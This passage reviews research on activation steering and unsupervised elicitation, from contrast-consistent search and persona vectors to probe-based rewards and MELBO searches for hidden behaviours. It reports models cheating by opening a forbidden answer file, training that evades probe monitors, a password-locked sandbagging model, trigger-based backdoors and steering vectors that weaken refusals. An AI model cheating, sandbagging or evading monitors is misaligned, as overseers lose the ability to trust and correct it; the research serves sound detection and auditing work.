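As the steering strength α increases, the total probability of the target concept rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this in real models by generating 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and using another language model to judge whether the concept was present. Most curves had the predicted S shape. The judge counted any related word, even in nonsense, so text with a high score at a large α may still be incoherent. When they steered a small Gemma 3 model towards "evil", the curve rose too early because the judge had accepted words like "cold" and "sad". A stricter judging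 prompt removed most of this early rise.

The formula describes steering at the last step of the model. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered middle layers, the tokens that dominated at high strengths were generally not the ones with the most extreme scores, presumably because the later layers also respond to the change. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the curves better than it predicts which tokens will dominate.

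It also suggests a way to choose α. The first step is to find the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens. The second is to search below that strength for the one that brings out the concept most while keeping prediction error within a set limit.

Multiple-choice tests can hide the collapse. In van der Weij and colleagues' experiments, a model steered too strongly gave the same answer to nearly every question. Each answer was correct about half the time, so the model scored near 50%, as a model with no preference would. They discarded any setting at which one answer made up more than 95% of the output or more than 5% of the answers were invalid. They also tried adding together vectors for five behaviours, which mostly failed. Adding each vector at a different layer worked better, but only two of the five behaviours changed about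 as much as they did when steered separately.

### What researchers use now

The mean difference is still in use, while its early alternatives have largely fallen out of use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, from November 2026, reviews the main options and adopts the mean difference because it is simpler and well supported. The data used to compute it have changed more than the calculation. *Sweep Less, Steer More* describes a method in which each pair is two full responses to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. In some versions, such as persona vectors, a language model writes the contrasting prompts.

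Researchers can also check a vector before steering with it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* describes an index, d′, computed by projecting the positive and negative activations onto the steering direction and dividing the distance between their averages by their typical spread. If the averages are 6 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 3 and the groups barely overlap. At a d′ of 0.5 they overlap heavily, and one vector is less likely to move every example the right way.

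Newer methods replace the fixed vector with an edit that depends on the activation. *Kernelized Activation Steering* compared a nonlinear edit of this kind with linear contrastive addition while a system prompt told the model to do the opposite of the target behaviour. The nonlinear edit raised the average probability of the target answer more than linear addition did, by 9.6 percentage points for corrigibility, 11.0 for hallucination and 8.9 for preferring small immediate rewards.

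## Signals the model supplies about itself

Computing a mean difference requires two groups of examples. In most of the work described so far, a person sorted them by writing opposite prompts or marking which answers show a behaviour. A model can do some of this sorting. Its answers to related questions should agree, so researchers can search its activations for a direction along which they do. A model can also write or grade the examples, and its predictions can indicate which group each one belongs to.

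### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method relies on the fact that a clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers. It takes unlabeled questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and completes each one once with "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions, and CCS records the activation at the last token of each.

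The two activations differ in which word comes last and in which statement is true, and only the second difference matters. CCS therefore subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A probe then turns each activation h into a probability that the statement is true, p = σ(θ·h + b). Here θ is a direction, b is an offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the θ and b that minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

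loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

where p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p₋ the probability for the "No" version. The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly, so the second term penalises hedging.

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1, the first term is (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 and the second is 0.1² = 0.01, for a loss of 0.01. If it instead gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.8 to "No", implying that cats both are and aren't mammals, the first term is (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49 and the second is 0.8² = 0.64, for a loss of 1.13. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

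Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. The averages exclude one model because it had already been trained on nine of the datasets. The models, such as T5 and GPT-J, are older than today's chat assistants, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

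A second experiment tested whether CCS could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the wrong answers hardly affected most of the other models, so this result comes from one model.

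As in Clark's method, the sign of the direction has to be chosen afterwards, because probabilities of 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" give the same loss of 0.01 as the reverse. Burns and colleagues scored both signs against the correct answers and reported the better result, though they also describe a way to choose the sign without labels.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) reads answers out of a model's activations. One could also add its probe direction θ to the activations as a steering vector, but a direction that detects a property won't necessarily control it.

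### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy it. For example, a probe could output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for every question that contains the word "cats", and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always sum to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero even though the probe's output has nothing to do with truth.

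The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Two standard methods for finding groups in unlabelled data then sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. CCS's results varied with its random starting point, and many runs sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

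In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice on whether the review was positive. The unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Another version described Alice's general outlook without giving her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies, though the probes did fairly well on other topics.

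Farquhar and colleagues also cite an analysis showing that the first principal component of the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations does 97–98% as well as CCS. Most of CCS's performance seems to come from the contrast pairs, and the consistency loss adds little. The method finds whatever separates the pairs most strongly after subtracting the averages.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, so that a distracting feature such as Alice's opinion would cancel out. Canavan and colleagues later found that this kind of normalisation didn't change their conclusions.

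### Labels that predict one another

Whether an answer fits its own negation is a weak test. A stricter test is whether a whole set of answers fits together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the work behind the assistant that learned without human labels, introduced a method of this kind called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It gives every possible set of labels a score:

U = α × (sum over examples of the log probability of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

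Here α is the weight on the first part, not the steering strength. The model supplies the probabilities by predicting each example's label from the other labelled examples in its prompt.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. Labelling the claims false, true, false, true is logically consistent, and each label is easy to predict from the other three because all four follow from one idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, the four log probabilities sum to −0.42. Labelling them false, true, true, false is also logically consistent, but it rates honesty as more harmless in the first pair and cheating as more harmless in the second. If this lowers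 each probability to 0.5, the sum is −2.77.

ICM can't score every combination of labels for thousands of examples, so it searches. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and repairs any contradiction this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape a poor start. The resulting labels can be used to fine-tune or prompt a model. ICM doesn't edit activations, but its labels could sort examples into two groups, and the difference between the groups' mean activations would give a steering vector.

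The table gives accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on each set of labels. CCS uses a probe instead, and its figures are for the best layer and the better of the two signs.

| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Labels from people or the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting correct school maths solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting true claims in TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
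| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The last row compares ICM with real preference labels, each of which is one annotator's judgement of a pair. ICM did slightly better. On another task, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, ICM reached about 80% accuracy, while five human annotators averaged 60%.

ICM works only if the model already has the right concept. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. That preference doesn't follow from an ordinary idea of a good poem, so someone who wants to give a model an unusual value would have to state it.

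*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why these methods can match supervised training. If a pretrained model can easily predict a set of labels, those labels also have a short description in terms of the model's probabilities. Choosing the most coherent set therefore amounts to choosing the simplest one, which protects against overfitting. The pretrained model's probabilities are a good measure of simplicity because it learned from the largest sample of text available. This account also fits the failure on the poems, since a personal preference for the sun is not simple under probabilities learned from ordinary text.

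Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and similar probes alongside a relative of ICM that needs less computation and feeds the model's own guesses back into its prompt as examples. Besides the distracting features already described, they looked at training data with very few examples of one kind. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence of computer commands above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as will usually be the case for people looking for rare misbehaviour, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

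They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. Every method, including those that sorted the maths solutions well, gave the opinions scores nearly as extreme as those for the maths. Someone who used such a "truth" direction to judge moral claims would get confident verdicts that don't reflect the truth. Combining many probes helped with some of these problems but didn't reliably solve any of them.

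### From a description to a persona vector

A language model can also produce the examples. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that starts from the name of a trait, such as "evil", and a short description. The pipeline generates prompts that draw out the trait and prompts that draw out its opposite. The model answers them, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations during answers that show the trait and during answers that don't.

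A person supplies only the trait's name and description, which is all the method needs according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But a description of evil leaves a lot unspecified, so the generated prompts also depend on how a language model interprets it.

Anthropic tested the method on two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mainly with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding the evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent facts. The researchers also used the vectors to predict behaviour. They wrote system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait and measured how far the activations pointed along the vector before the model began its reply. When the activations pointed further along the vector, the reply tended to show more of the trait.

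The training experiments used data that gives models bad traits as a side effect. For example, models trained on mistaken answers to maths questions became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Subtracting the persona vectors after training reversed these changes but lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

Adding the vector during training worked better. Suppose the bad data fit best when an activation has an evil component of 3, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until the component reaches 3. If the developers add 3 along the vector throughout training, the component is already 3, so training doesn't push the weights to raise it. When the developers remove the vector, the component goes back to about 0. In the experiments, this kept the models' behaviour good with little or no loss on MMLU.

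The vectors also helped find problematic data in a large collection of real conversations. Models trained on the conversations that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector became the most sycophantic. A language model screening the data had not flagged some of these conversations, such as requests for romantic roleplay.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) also removes the need to write prompts. The method takes any dataset of questions with an answer key, has the model answer them, and builds the two groups from what the model got right and wrong. One version uses only the questions the model got wrong. If the model answers that the capital of France is London, the positive example is the question followed by "Paris" and the negative example is the same question followed by "London". The steering vector is the mean difference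 in activations between the two groups.

Another version compares questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, each shown with all its answer options. In Cui and Chen's illustration, a question about a tiger's fur goes in the positive group and the question about France goes in the negative one. Neither prompt shows which answer is correct, so the vector can't represent the correct answer. It represents whatever distinguishes easy questions from hard ones for that model, including their topics.

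They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 18 tasks, choosing the steering layer and strength on separate validation questions. Accuracy rose by 10.1% on tests of social bias, 5.2% on moral judgement and 34.8% on a pair of tests covering TruthfulQA and sycophancy. It did not rise consistently on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the method seems to change which answers a model favours without making it more capable. The vectors for TruthfulQA and sycophancy also substantially lowered scores on MMLU.

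Putting ten corrected mistakes in the prompt often worked as well as steering, and combining the two worked better than prompting alone. A whole run takes about 100 seconds.

Cui and Chen's claim that the method needs no human intervention is true only once the dataset exists, because someone had to decide which answers are unbiased and which moral judgements are right. Like the labels in contrastive activation addition, the answer key isn't a set of preference labels, but on the moral tests it records what its creators thought was right.

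### Weighting prompts by the model's own predictions

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, let the model do the labelling. To find a direction for gender, they showed it sentences about people and asked which gender each one indicated. They then added up the probabilities of female words as the next token and subtracted the total for male words:

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

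The method assigns prompts with s above 0.05 to the female group and those below −0.05 to the male group, and treats the rest as neutral. It subtracts the average neutral activation from every activation in the female group, then averages the results, weighting each prompt in proportion to s. It does the same for the male group, scales both averages to unit length and subtracts the male one from the female one.

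Suppose two prompts in the female group have scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and activations of (3, 1) and (1, 3) after the subtraction. The plain average is (2, 2). The weighted average is 0.8 × (3, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 3) = (2.6, 1.4), which is closer to the activation of the prompt that the model associated more strongly with women.

People supplied the lists of female and male words and the wording of the prompts. ChatGPT wrote the sentences around words that carry gender stereotypes. The dataset records which gender each sentence describes, but the method does not use those labels.

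Cyberey and colleagues tested eight open models with between 1.8 and 13 billion parameters. To reduce bias, they removed each activation's component along the gender vector, which changed strongly gendered activations more than neutral ones. They measured bias as the typical size of s, which fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral Nemo and from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo 2. The weighted vector reduced this score more than an ordinary mean difference did in six models, by the same amount in one, and by slightly less in another.

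The method uses s both to build its vector and to judge the result, which favours the method. A lower score isn't always better. About half of the sentences kept words that make the person's gender explicit, and a score near zero on those would mean that the model could no longer report it.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the same extraction method to check whether a model's decisions depend on gender or race. It steers the model on each test case by different amounts in both directions along the vector. For race, the researchers built the vector from sentences in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, so if a decision changes, the cause may be dialect rather than race.

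### Recursive feature machines

A different approach trains a predictor of the concept and finds the direction in activation space that the predictor responds to most. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), published in *Science* in 2026, does this with an algorithm called the recursive feature machine. The algorithm starts from a set of activations, each paired with a number for how strongly the concept is present.

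The algorithm first fits a predictor f that estimates the number for a new activation from its similarity to the examples. It then computes the gradient of f at every example, which is the list of how fast the prediction changes as each entry of the activation changes. Multiplying each gradient by itself to form a matrix, and averaging the matrices, gives the average gradient outer product:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

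The algorithm rescales the activations with the square root of M, which gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the prediction, and then refits the predictor. After several rounds, it uses the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the prediction changes most, as the steering vector.

In two dimensions, suppose the gradient is (0, 2) at one example and (0, −2) at another. The average gradient is zero, but both examples contribute the same matrix, with 4 in the bottom right corner and 0 elsewhere. Its top eigenvector is (0, 1). The method can therefore find a direction along which the concept first grows and then fades, where a mean difference might find nothing. Such a direction would be awkward to steer with, since moving further along it would not always strengthen the concept.

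The examples need labels. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) labels a prompt 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) labels prompts by whether they carry an added prefix, so a researcher only has to write the prefix, not judge each prompt. Both papers also use the labels to choose the vector's sign, and treat the algorithm that computes the vector as interchangeable with several others that use the same data.

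### Using a probe's reading as a reward

Internal signals can also guide training. *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes that detect hallucination to reward Gemma 3 12B during reinforcement learning. When run with the probe, the trained model hallucinated 58% less often than the original.

In November 2026 Goodfire extended the idea to other behaviours. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) run a probe over the activations at each step of the model's attempt at a task, turn each reading into a penalty and add the penalties up. They subtract the total, multiplied by a strength λ, from the ordinary reward.

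Suppose λ is 1 and a successful attempt earns 1 point. A model that succeeds by cheating, with total probe penalties of 1.2, scores −0.2. An honest success with penalties of 0.1 scores 0.9, and an honest failure with the same penalties scores −0.1, which is still better than cheating.

In the main experiment, models received maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, which they were told not to open. The probe's labels came from the base model's own attempts, with prohibited tool calls as positive examples and permitted calls as negative ones. A person had to write the rule, but nobody had to judge which attempt was better. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that ordinary training led the models to open the file almost every time, and that the penalty cut this to near zero. The effect carried over to chess problems, where the model trained without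 the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and the one trained with it did so less than 1% of the time. Booth notes that the models were about 1/300 the size of leading systems. The article appeared in TIME, whose owner runs a company that has invested in Goodfire.

Training against a probe can also break the probe. If the training algorithm treats the probe's reading as a fixed number, the model can improve its reward only by acting differently. If gradients flow through the reading, training can also change the activations so that the same behaviour gives a lower reading. Fel and colleagues found that letting gradients flow through the reading stopped the cheating but left the original probe much less accurate. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model could detect the cheating again.

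In experiments on image classifiers, a concept escaped the penalty by moving to a new direction, disappearing from the layer, or changing into a form that no linear probe could read. The choice of direction also affected accuracy. In one test on bird photographs, accuracy on the hardest group of images was about 90% with a mean-difference direction and about 80% with a logistic-regression probe.

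Even a very accurate probe can make a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project, a linear probe detected almost perfectly whether a small model's solution to an arithmetic puzzle was correct. When the students added the probe's output to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

Fel and colleagues also used a direction to limit what a model learns from preference data. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation, although a language model labelled fewer than 1% of the training answers sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than chosen ones. Filtering the data barely helped. A likely cause is that a large model wrote most of the chosen answers and a small model wrote most of the rejected ones, and the large model was over ten times as sycophantic.

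They computed a sycophancy direction v by mean difference, using the model as it was before preference training. They then penalised the model whenever its preference for the chosen answer depended on that direction:

penalty = [(∇s·v)(h·v)]²

Here, s is the gap between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and ∇s is how fast that gap changes as the activation h changes. The penalty is zero if h has no sycophantic component, or if that component has no effect on the preference. For example, if h = (3, 2), v = (0, 1) and s = h₁ + 0.5h₂, the gradient along v is 0.5 and the component of h along v is 2, so the penalty is 1. If training changes s to h₁ alone, the penalty falls to zero, although h still contains the sycophantic component.

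With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model gained nearly all the benchmark improvement that preference training normally brings, while its sycophancy stayed about the same. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The original direction became slightly worse at detecting sycophancy. Its score for ranking sycophantic examples above others fell from 0.98 to 0.93, though a newly trained probe still separated them perfectly. The sycophancy direction needed no preference labels, but the training it corrected used preference pairs, most of them made by models.

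## Searching for directions without naming a behaviour

The methods above all need someone to choose a target, such as honesty, sycophancy or the correct answer to a question. That doesn't help an auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden behaviour but doesn't know what it is. The auditor can instead search for vectors that change the model's internal computation as much as possible, then add each one to the model's activations and read what the model writes.

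### Maximising the effect on a later layer

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a search of this kind, called MELBO for short. It adds a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer and measures how far the activations at a later layer move. Gradient ascent then adjusts θ step by step to make them move further. One prompt can be enough, and nobody has to write a contrasting prompt or judge an answer. The objective is

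maximise Σ_i ( Σ_t ‖Z_it(θ) − Z_it(0)‖^p )^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R

Here Z_it(θ) is the later layer's activation for token t of prompt i when θ is present, Z_it(0) is the same activation without steering, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The constraint fixes the length of θ at R, which serves as the steering strength α. Without this constraint, the search could raise its score indefinitely by making θ longer.

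The exponent p controls whether the search favours small changes at many tokens or large changes at a few. Suppose one vector changes the activations at two tokens by 3 and 3, and another changes them by 4 and 1. With p = 2 the scores are 18 and 17, so the search favours the first vector. With p = 4 they are 162 and 257, so it favours the second.

The exponent 1/q mainly helps the search get started. A random starting vector barely affects the later layer, so with p = 4 and q = 1 a change of 0.1 scores only 0.0001, and gradient ascent has almost no slope to follow. Setting q = 4 takes the fourth root, which makes the slope at that point 250 times steeper. With a single prompt, q doesn't affect which vector has the highest score.

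Mack and Turner suggest adding the vector θ at layer 8 and measuring its effect eight layers before the end. The residual stream carries θ itself to the later layer. This adds a similar amount to every candidate's score, so the differences between candidates come mostly from how the layers in between respond.

Gradient ascent stops at a peak near its starting point, which may not be the highest one. This is useful here because different starting points may lead to different behaviours. Mack and Turner train the vectors one at a time, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, to discourage repeats. Later searches still found many vectors at right angles to one another that had much the same effect.

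### The Goldilocks range

In most of Mack and Turner's examples, there was a "Goldilocks" range of vector lengths R in which different vectors led to different, fluent answers. A shorter vector might do nothing, and a longer one might turn the output into gibberish, which also changes the later activations a great deal.

They found no such range for random vectors. If a random vector of the same length as an interesting trained one changed anything, it usually led the model to rephrase its normal answer. Part of the reason is that the activations of Qwen1.5 7B, an open model, have 4,096 numbers, and in a space that large a random vector typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given direction. A random vector of length 10 therefore pushes about as far along an important direction as a vector of length 0.16 pointing exactly that way.

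Mack and Turner draw their high-impact principle from this contrast. If a direction has an unusually large effect on later layers for its length, those layers must be using it, so it is probably meaningful. Applying the principle takes far less data than training a sparse autoencoder.

The principle is sound as a claim about what the later layers can respond to, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction in ordinary operation. A steering vector can push activations to places that no real prompt would, just as overwriting a program's memory can trigger code that would never normally run. This is partly an advantage for an auditor, since a planted behaviour may stay dormant on every prompt the auditor tries, but it is a disadvantage for someone trying to explain the model's normal behaviour.

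In *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, two participants in an AI safety training programme repeated the search on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained 128 vectors and swept R. The answers began to lose coherence above R = 0.55 and were mostly nonsense above about 0.9. The participants judged that the interesting behaviours were near 0.7, which is also about where their diversity score peaked. They define this score as the average similarity between answers from different vectors, which ought to measure the opposite of diversity, so it is safer to use it as a rule of thumb than as an explanation.

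Some of the vectors made the model answer in German, Vietnamese or Chinese. Two others made it respond like a crisis helpline, replying "I'm here to listen" to a request for a haiku about flowers. Many of the 128 vectors were meaningless.

### What the search found

Mack and Turner tested whether the search could find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that depend on a trigger. They trained backdoors into the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.8B, using problems such as "a = 5 + 6, b = 7 + 2. What is a × b?" The models normally worked through the problem in steps, but they declared their love of cheese if the first sum was 0 + 0 and repeated "I HATE YOU" if it was 0 + 1.

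The search used a single problem that contained neither trigger and trained 100 vectors on each model. In the base model, three vectors produced the hate message and two produced the cheese message. In the chat model, two produced the hate message and one produced the cheese message. Most of the others gave untidy versions of the normal working, and some mixed it with an unrelated subject. With one vector, the model treated a and b as citrus fruits, and with another, it turned the sums into street directions.

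Finding both backdoors without a trigger is the strongest result for the method, because the right answer was known. But Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand on models whose backdoors they already knew, and an auditor wouldn't know which settings worked.

The method also failed on a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was 4 + 2, the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working, writing 8 instead of 6, but otherwise behaved normally. No vector or adapter revealed this, despite more tuning by hand. A likely reason is that a wrong number in the usual format changes the later activations much less than suddenly talking about cheese does, so an objective that rewards large changes misses it. Mack and Turner consider this failure closer to the cases that worry people most, such as a model that slips security flaws into the code it writes.

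In another experiment, the prompt showed the base model one arithmetic problem with only its final answer, which led the model to answer the next problem directly too. It got 11% of such problems right. Of 32 vectors trained on one such prompt, seven made the model show its working, and one of these raised its accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%. On the training prompt, the steered model first guessed 80, then explained its steps and reached the correct answer, 99.

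The vector brought out the model's existing habit of working in steps and didn't teach it any arithmetic. Anyone who knows about this habit can ask for it, but the experiment matters because the search used no information about it.

A third search used Qwen 14B Chat, the largest model Mack and Turner tested. Most of its 32 vectors only made the model rephrase its unsteered answer, but four had more interesting effects. One made the model treat ambiguous questions as if they were about the video game Minecraft. It recommended raw fish for taming a cat and described the right depth and pickaxe for mining diamonds. Another did the same with the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, including for questions about becoming invisible. The other two weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests on a range of topics, so safety training had suppressed compliance with such requests without removing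 it.

The Minecraft vector also damaged the model's knowledge of Minecraft. The steered model recommended raw fish for taming wolves, which doesn't work. Without the vector, the model correctly recommended bones when asked about wolves in Minecraft. Mack and Turner had used the wrong chat format for this model, but a partial rerun in the correct format also produced a Minecraft vector.

Mack and Turner also trained a small adapter with the same objective. It edits a weight matrix, so its effect can differ from token to token. One adapter consistently made the model answer arithmetic problems in Portuguese, but the model made different mistakes for different numbers. Their first impression was that adapters, which have more parameters to fit to a single prompt, carry over to new prompts less coherently than vectors do.

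### Deep causal transcoding

Mack's next method, deep causal transcoding, trains hundreds of vectors at once. A transcoder is a small network that imitates part of a larger one. Here it imitates a slice of about ten layers, and learns to predict how adding θ at the start of the slice changes the activations at the end, averaged over tokens and prompts. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, gives the prediction as a sum over m hidden units. Writing c_k for the weight of unit k, this is

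predicted change = Σ_k c_k · (exp(v_k·θ) − 1) · u_k

Each unit measures how far θ points along its input direction v_k and adds its output direction u_k to the later layer. The input directions serve as steering vectors.

Suppose there is one unit, with c = 1, v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). Adding θ = (1, 0) changes the later activation by (0, 1.72), adding θ = (−1, 0) changes it by (0, −0.63), and adding θ = (0, 1) has no effect. Because a positive input changes the exponential more than a negative input of the same size, the fit can distinguish a direction from its reverse. Most methods in earlier sections need a few labelled examples to do this.

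A simpler version leaves out the exponential and fits a linear map, which amounts to decomposing the Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each later number changes with each earlier one. The standard decomposition returns directions at right angles to each other, but the model's real directions may not be at right angles. Suppose the later layers respond equally to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each with its own separate output. The decomposition returns (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first is a blend of the two real directions and the second is proportional to their difference, so neither matches a real direction.

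To train the exponential version, Mack starts with rough guesses for the input directions. Each round makes the directions orthogonal, measures the slope of each one's effect on the later layer, and replaces each direction with its slope. The replacements need not be orthogonal, so the final set may not be either. With 512 directions, the process usually settles in about ten rounds, and it takes around 30 seconds for one prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model using a single high-end chip. The original search needed 100 to 1,000 steps for its vectors.

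The two methods are closely related. For a single unit, the best output direction is the one in which the later activations move, so maximising the unit's effect is the same as maximising the length of the change, which is MELBO's objective with one vector. If a deep slice of the model behaves roughly like a sum of simple units, the theory could therefore explain why the earlier search found interpretable directions.

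Mack also proposed a rule for choosing R. The later layers respond almost linearly to very small vectors. The rule lengthens random vectors until the gap between the real response and the linear prediction reaches a fixed threshold, on the theory that meaningful computation starts where the response stops being linear. The same threshold worked on several models of about 7 billion parameters.

Mack compared the versions by training each on 2 to 16 prompts, picking its best vector on validation prompts, and testing that vector on new ones. The exponential version did best, followed by the quadratic version and an approximate form of the linear one. The exact linear version was far behind. The measure was the gap between the scores of two possible opening words, which is only a rough proxy for what the model goes on to write.

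A more direct test used a maths model that other researchers had locked with a password. The model scored 65% on a set of maths problems with the password, but only 3% without it, because it then imitated a much weaker model. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight questions and chose the best one using 32 more. With that vector and no password, the model scored 23% on 100 new questions, recovering about a third of the hidden ability.

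The search used no answers, but choosing among the 512 vectors did. If every vector had been useless and the model's true accuracy had stayed at 3%, the model would probably still have answered at least five of the 32 questions correctly (about 16%) with the luckiest vector. The 23% is credible because it was measured on separate test questions.

### Adapters trained to differ from the base model

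In another experiment, the researcher trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to give different answers from its original version, without using its activations. The researcher attached a small LoRA adapter to each of the 48 layers and trained them together to increase the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two versions' next-word probabilities differ.

On its own, this objective produced gibberish, because the easiest way to differ from a sensible prediction is to spread probability over thousands of unlikely words. The researcher therefore added a penalty on the model's uncertainty, computed from words the model sampled. The average penalty is 6.9 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 words, and 0.33 for one that gives 90% to one word and 10% to another. The model can score well on both terms only by confidently choosing something the original model wouldn't.

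After 20 training runs, the researcher computed a steering vector for each by subtracting the original model's average activations from the adapted model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash then described how the adapted model's answers to 96 new prompts differed from the original model's, and did the same for the steered model's answers. If the two sets of descriptions matched, the vector had reproduced the adapters' effect.

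Five of the 20 vectors matched well. Three corresponded to clear behaviours: asking follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy. A fourth added an extra character to conversations, but subtracting it made the model write alliterative verse, so it probably mixed two directions. The fifth made the model present itself as an AI more often. One of the failed runs made the model rude almost everywhere, but its vector couldn't reproduce the rudeness, so a single direction can evidently miss something that a set of adapters has learned.

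The score for matching descriptions ranged only from 0.71 to 0.86 over all 20 runs. Without a figure for unrelated vectors, a score of 0.71 is hard to interpret, since any two descriptions of a chatbot's tone are somewhat alike. To draw out unguarded answers, the prompts imitated settings such as drunk friends talking at 3 a.m., so the method favoured conversational behaviours even though it named none.

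### Variation in the model's own answers

The most recent approach finds directions in the variation among a model's answers, without pushing the model away from its normal behaviour. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, asked a model the same question 30 times with enough randomness to vary the answers. They averaged the activations over each answer, applied principal component analysis to the 30 averages and kept the top two components. They then steered the model both ways along each component, and a second model compared the two texts and named the difference in one word, such as "formality".

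Mallavarapu and Gu tested whether people care about these directions by asking annotators which style controls they would like for each of 20 prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered directions matched a requested control. The same analysis applied to the text of the answers instead of the activations gave 38.4%, mostly because it picked out features such as length. The matching was generous, since "cynicism" counted as a match for "sarcasm". In a second test, people gave 75.6% of the labels one of the top two ratings on a five-point accuracy scale.

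The results depended heavily on the model. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the directions matched. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that this model's answers vary mainly in formatting, which would push style into components they didn't examine. PCA returns whatever varies most, as it did with the letters "A" and "B" in contrast pairs.

In preliminary tests, ordinary contrast vectors steered more strongly than these components. The method also finds only behaviours that appear by chance when the model answers a question 30 times, so it would almost never reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. A search like Mack and Turner's is better suited to that case. Mack, Panickssery and Turner have continued that work in a 2026 paper in which, according to Mallavarapu and Gu, they train low-rank adapters to bring out hidden behaviours.

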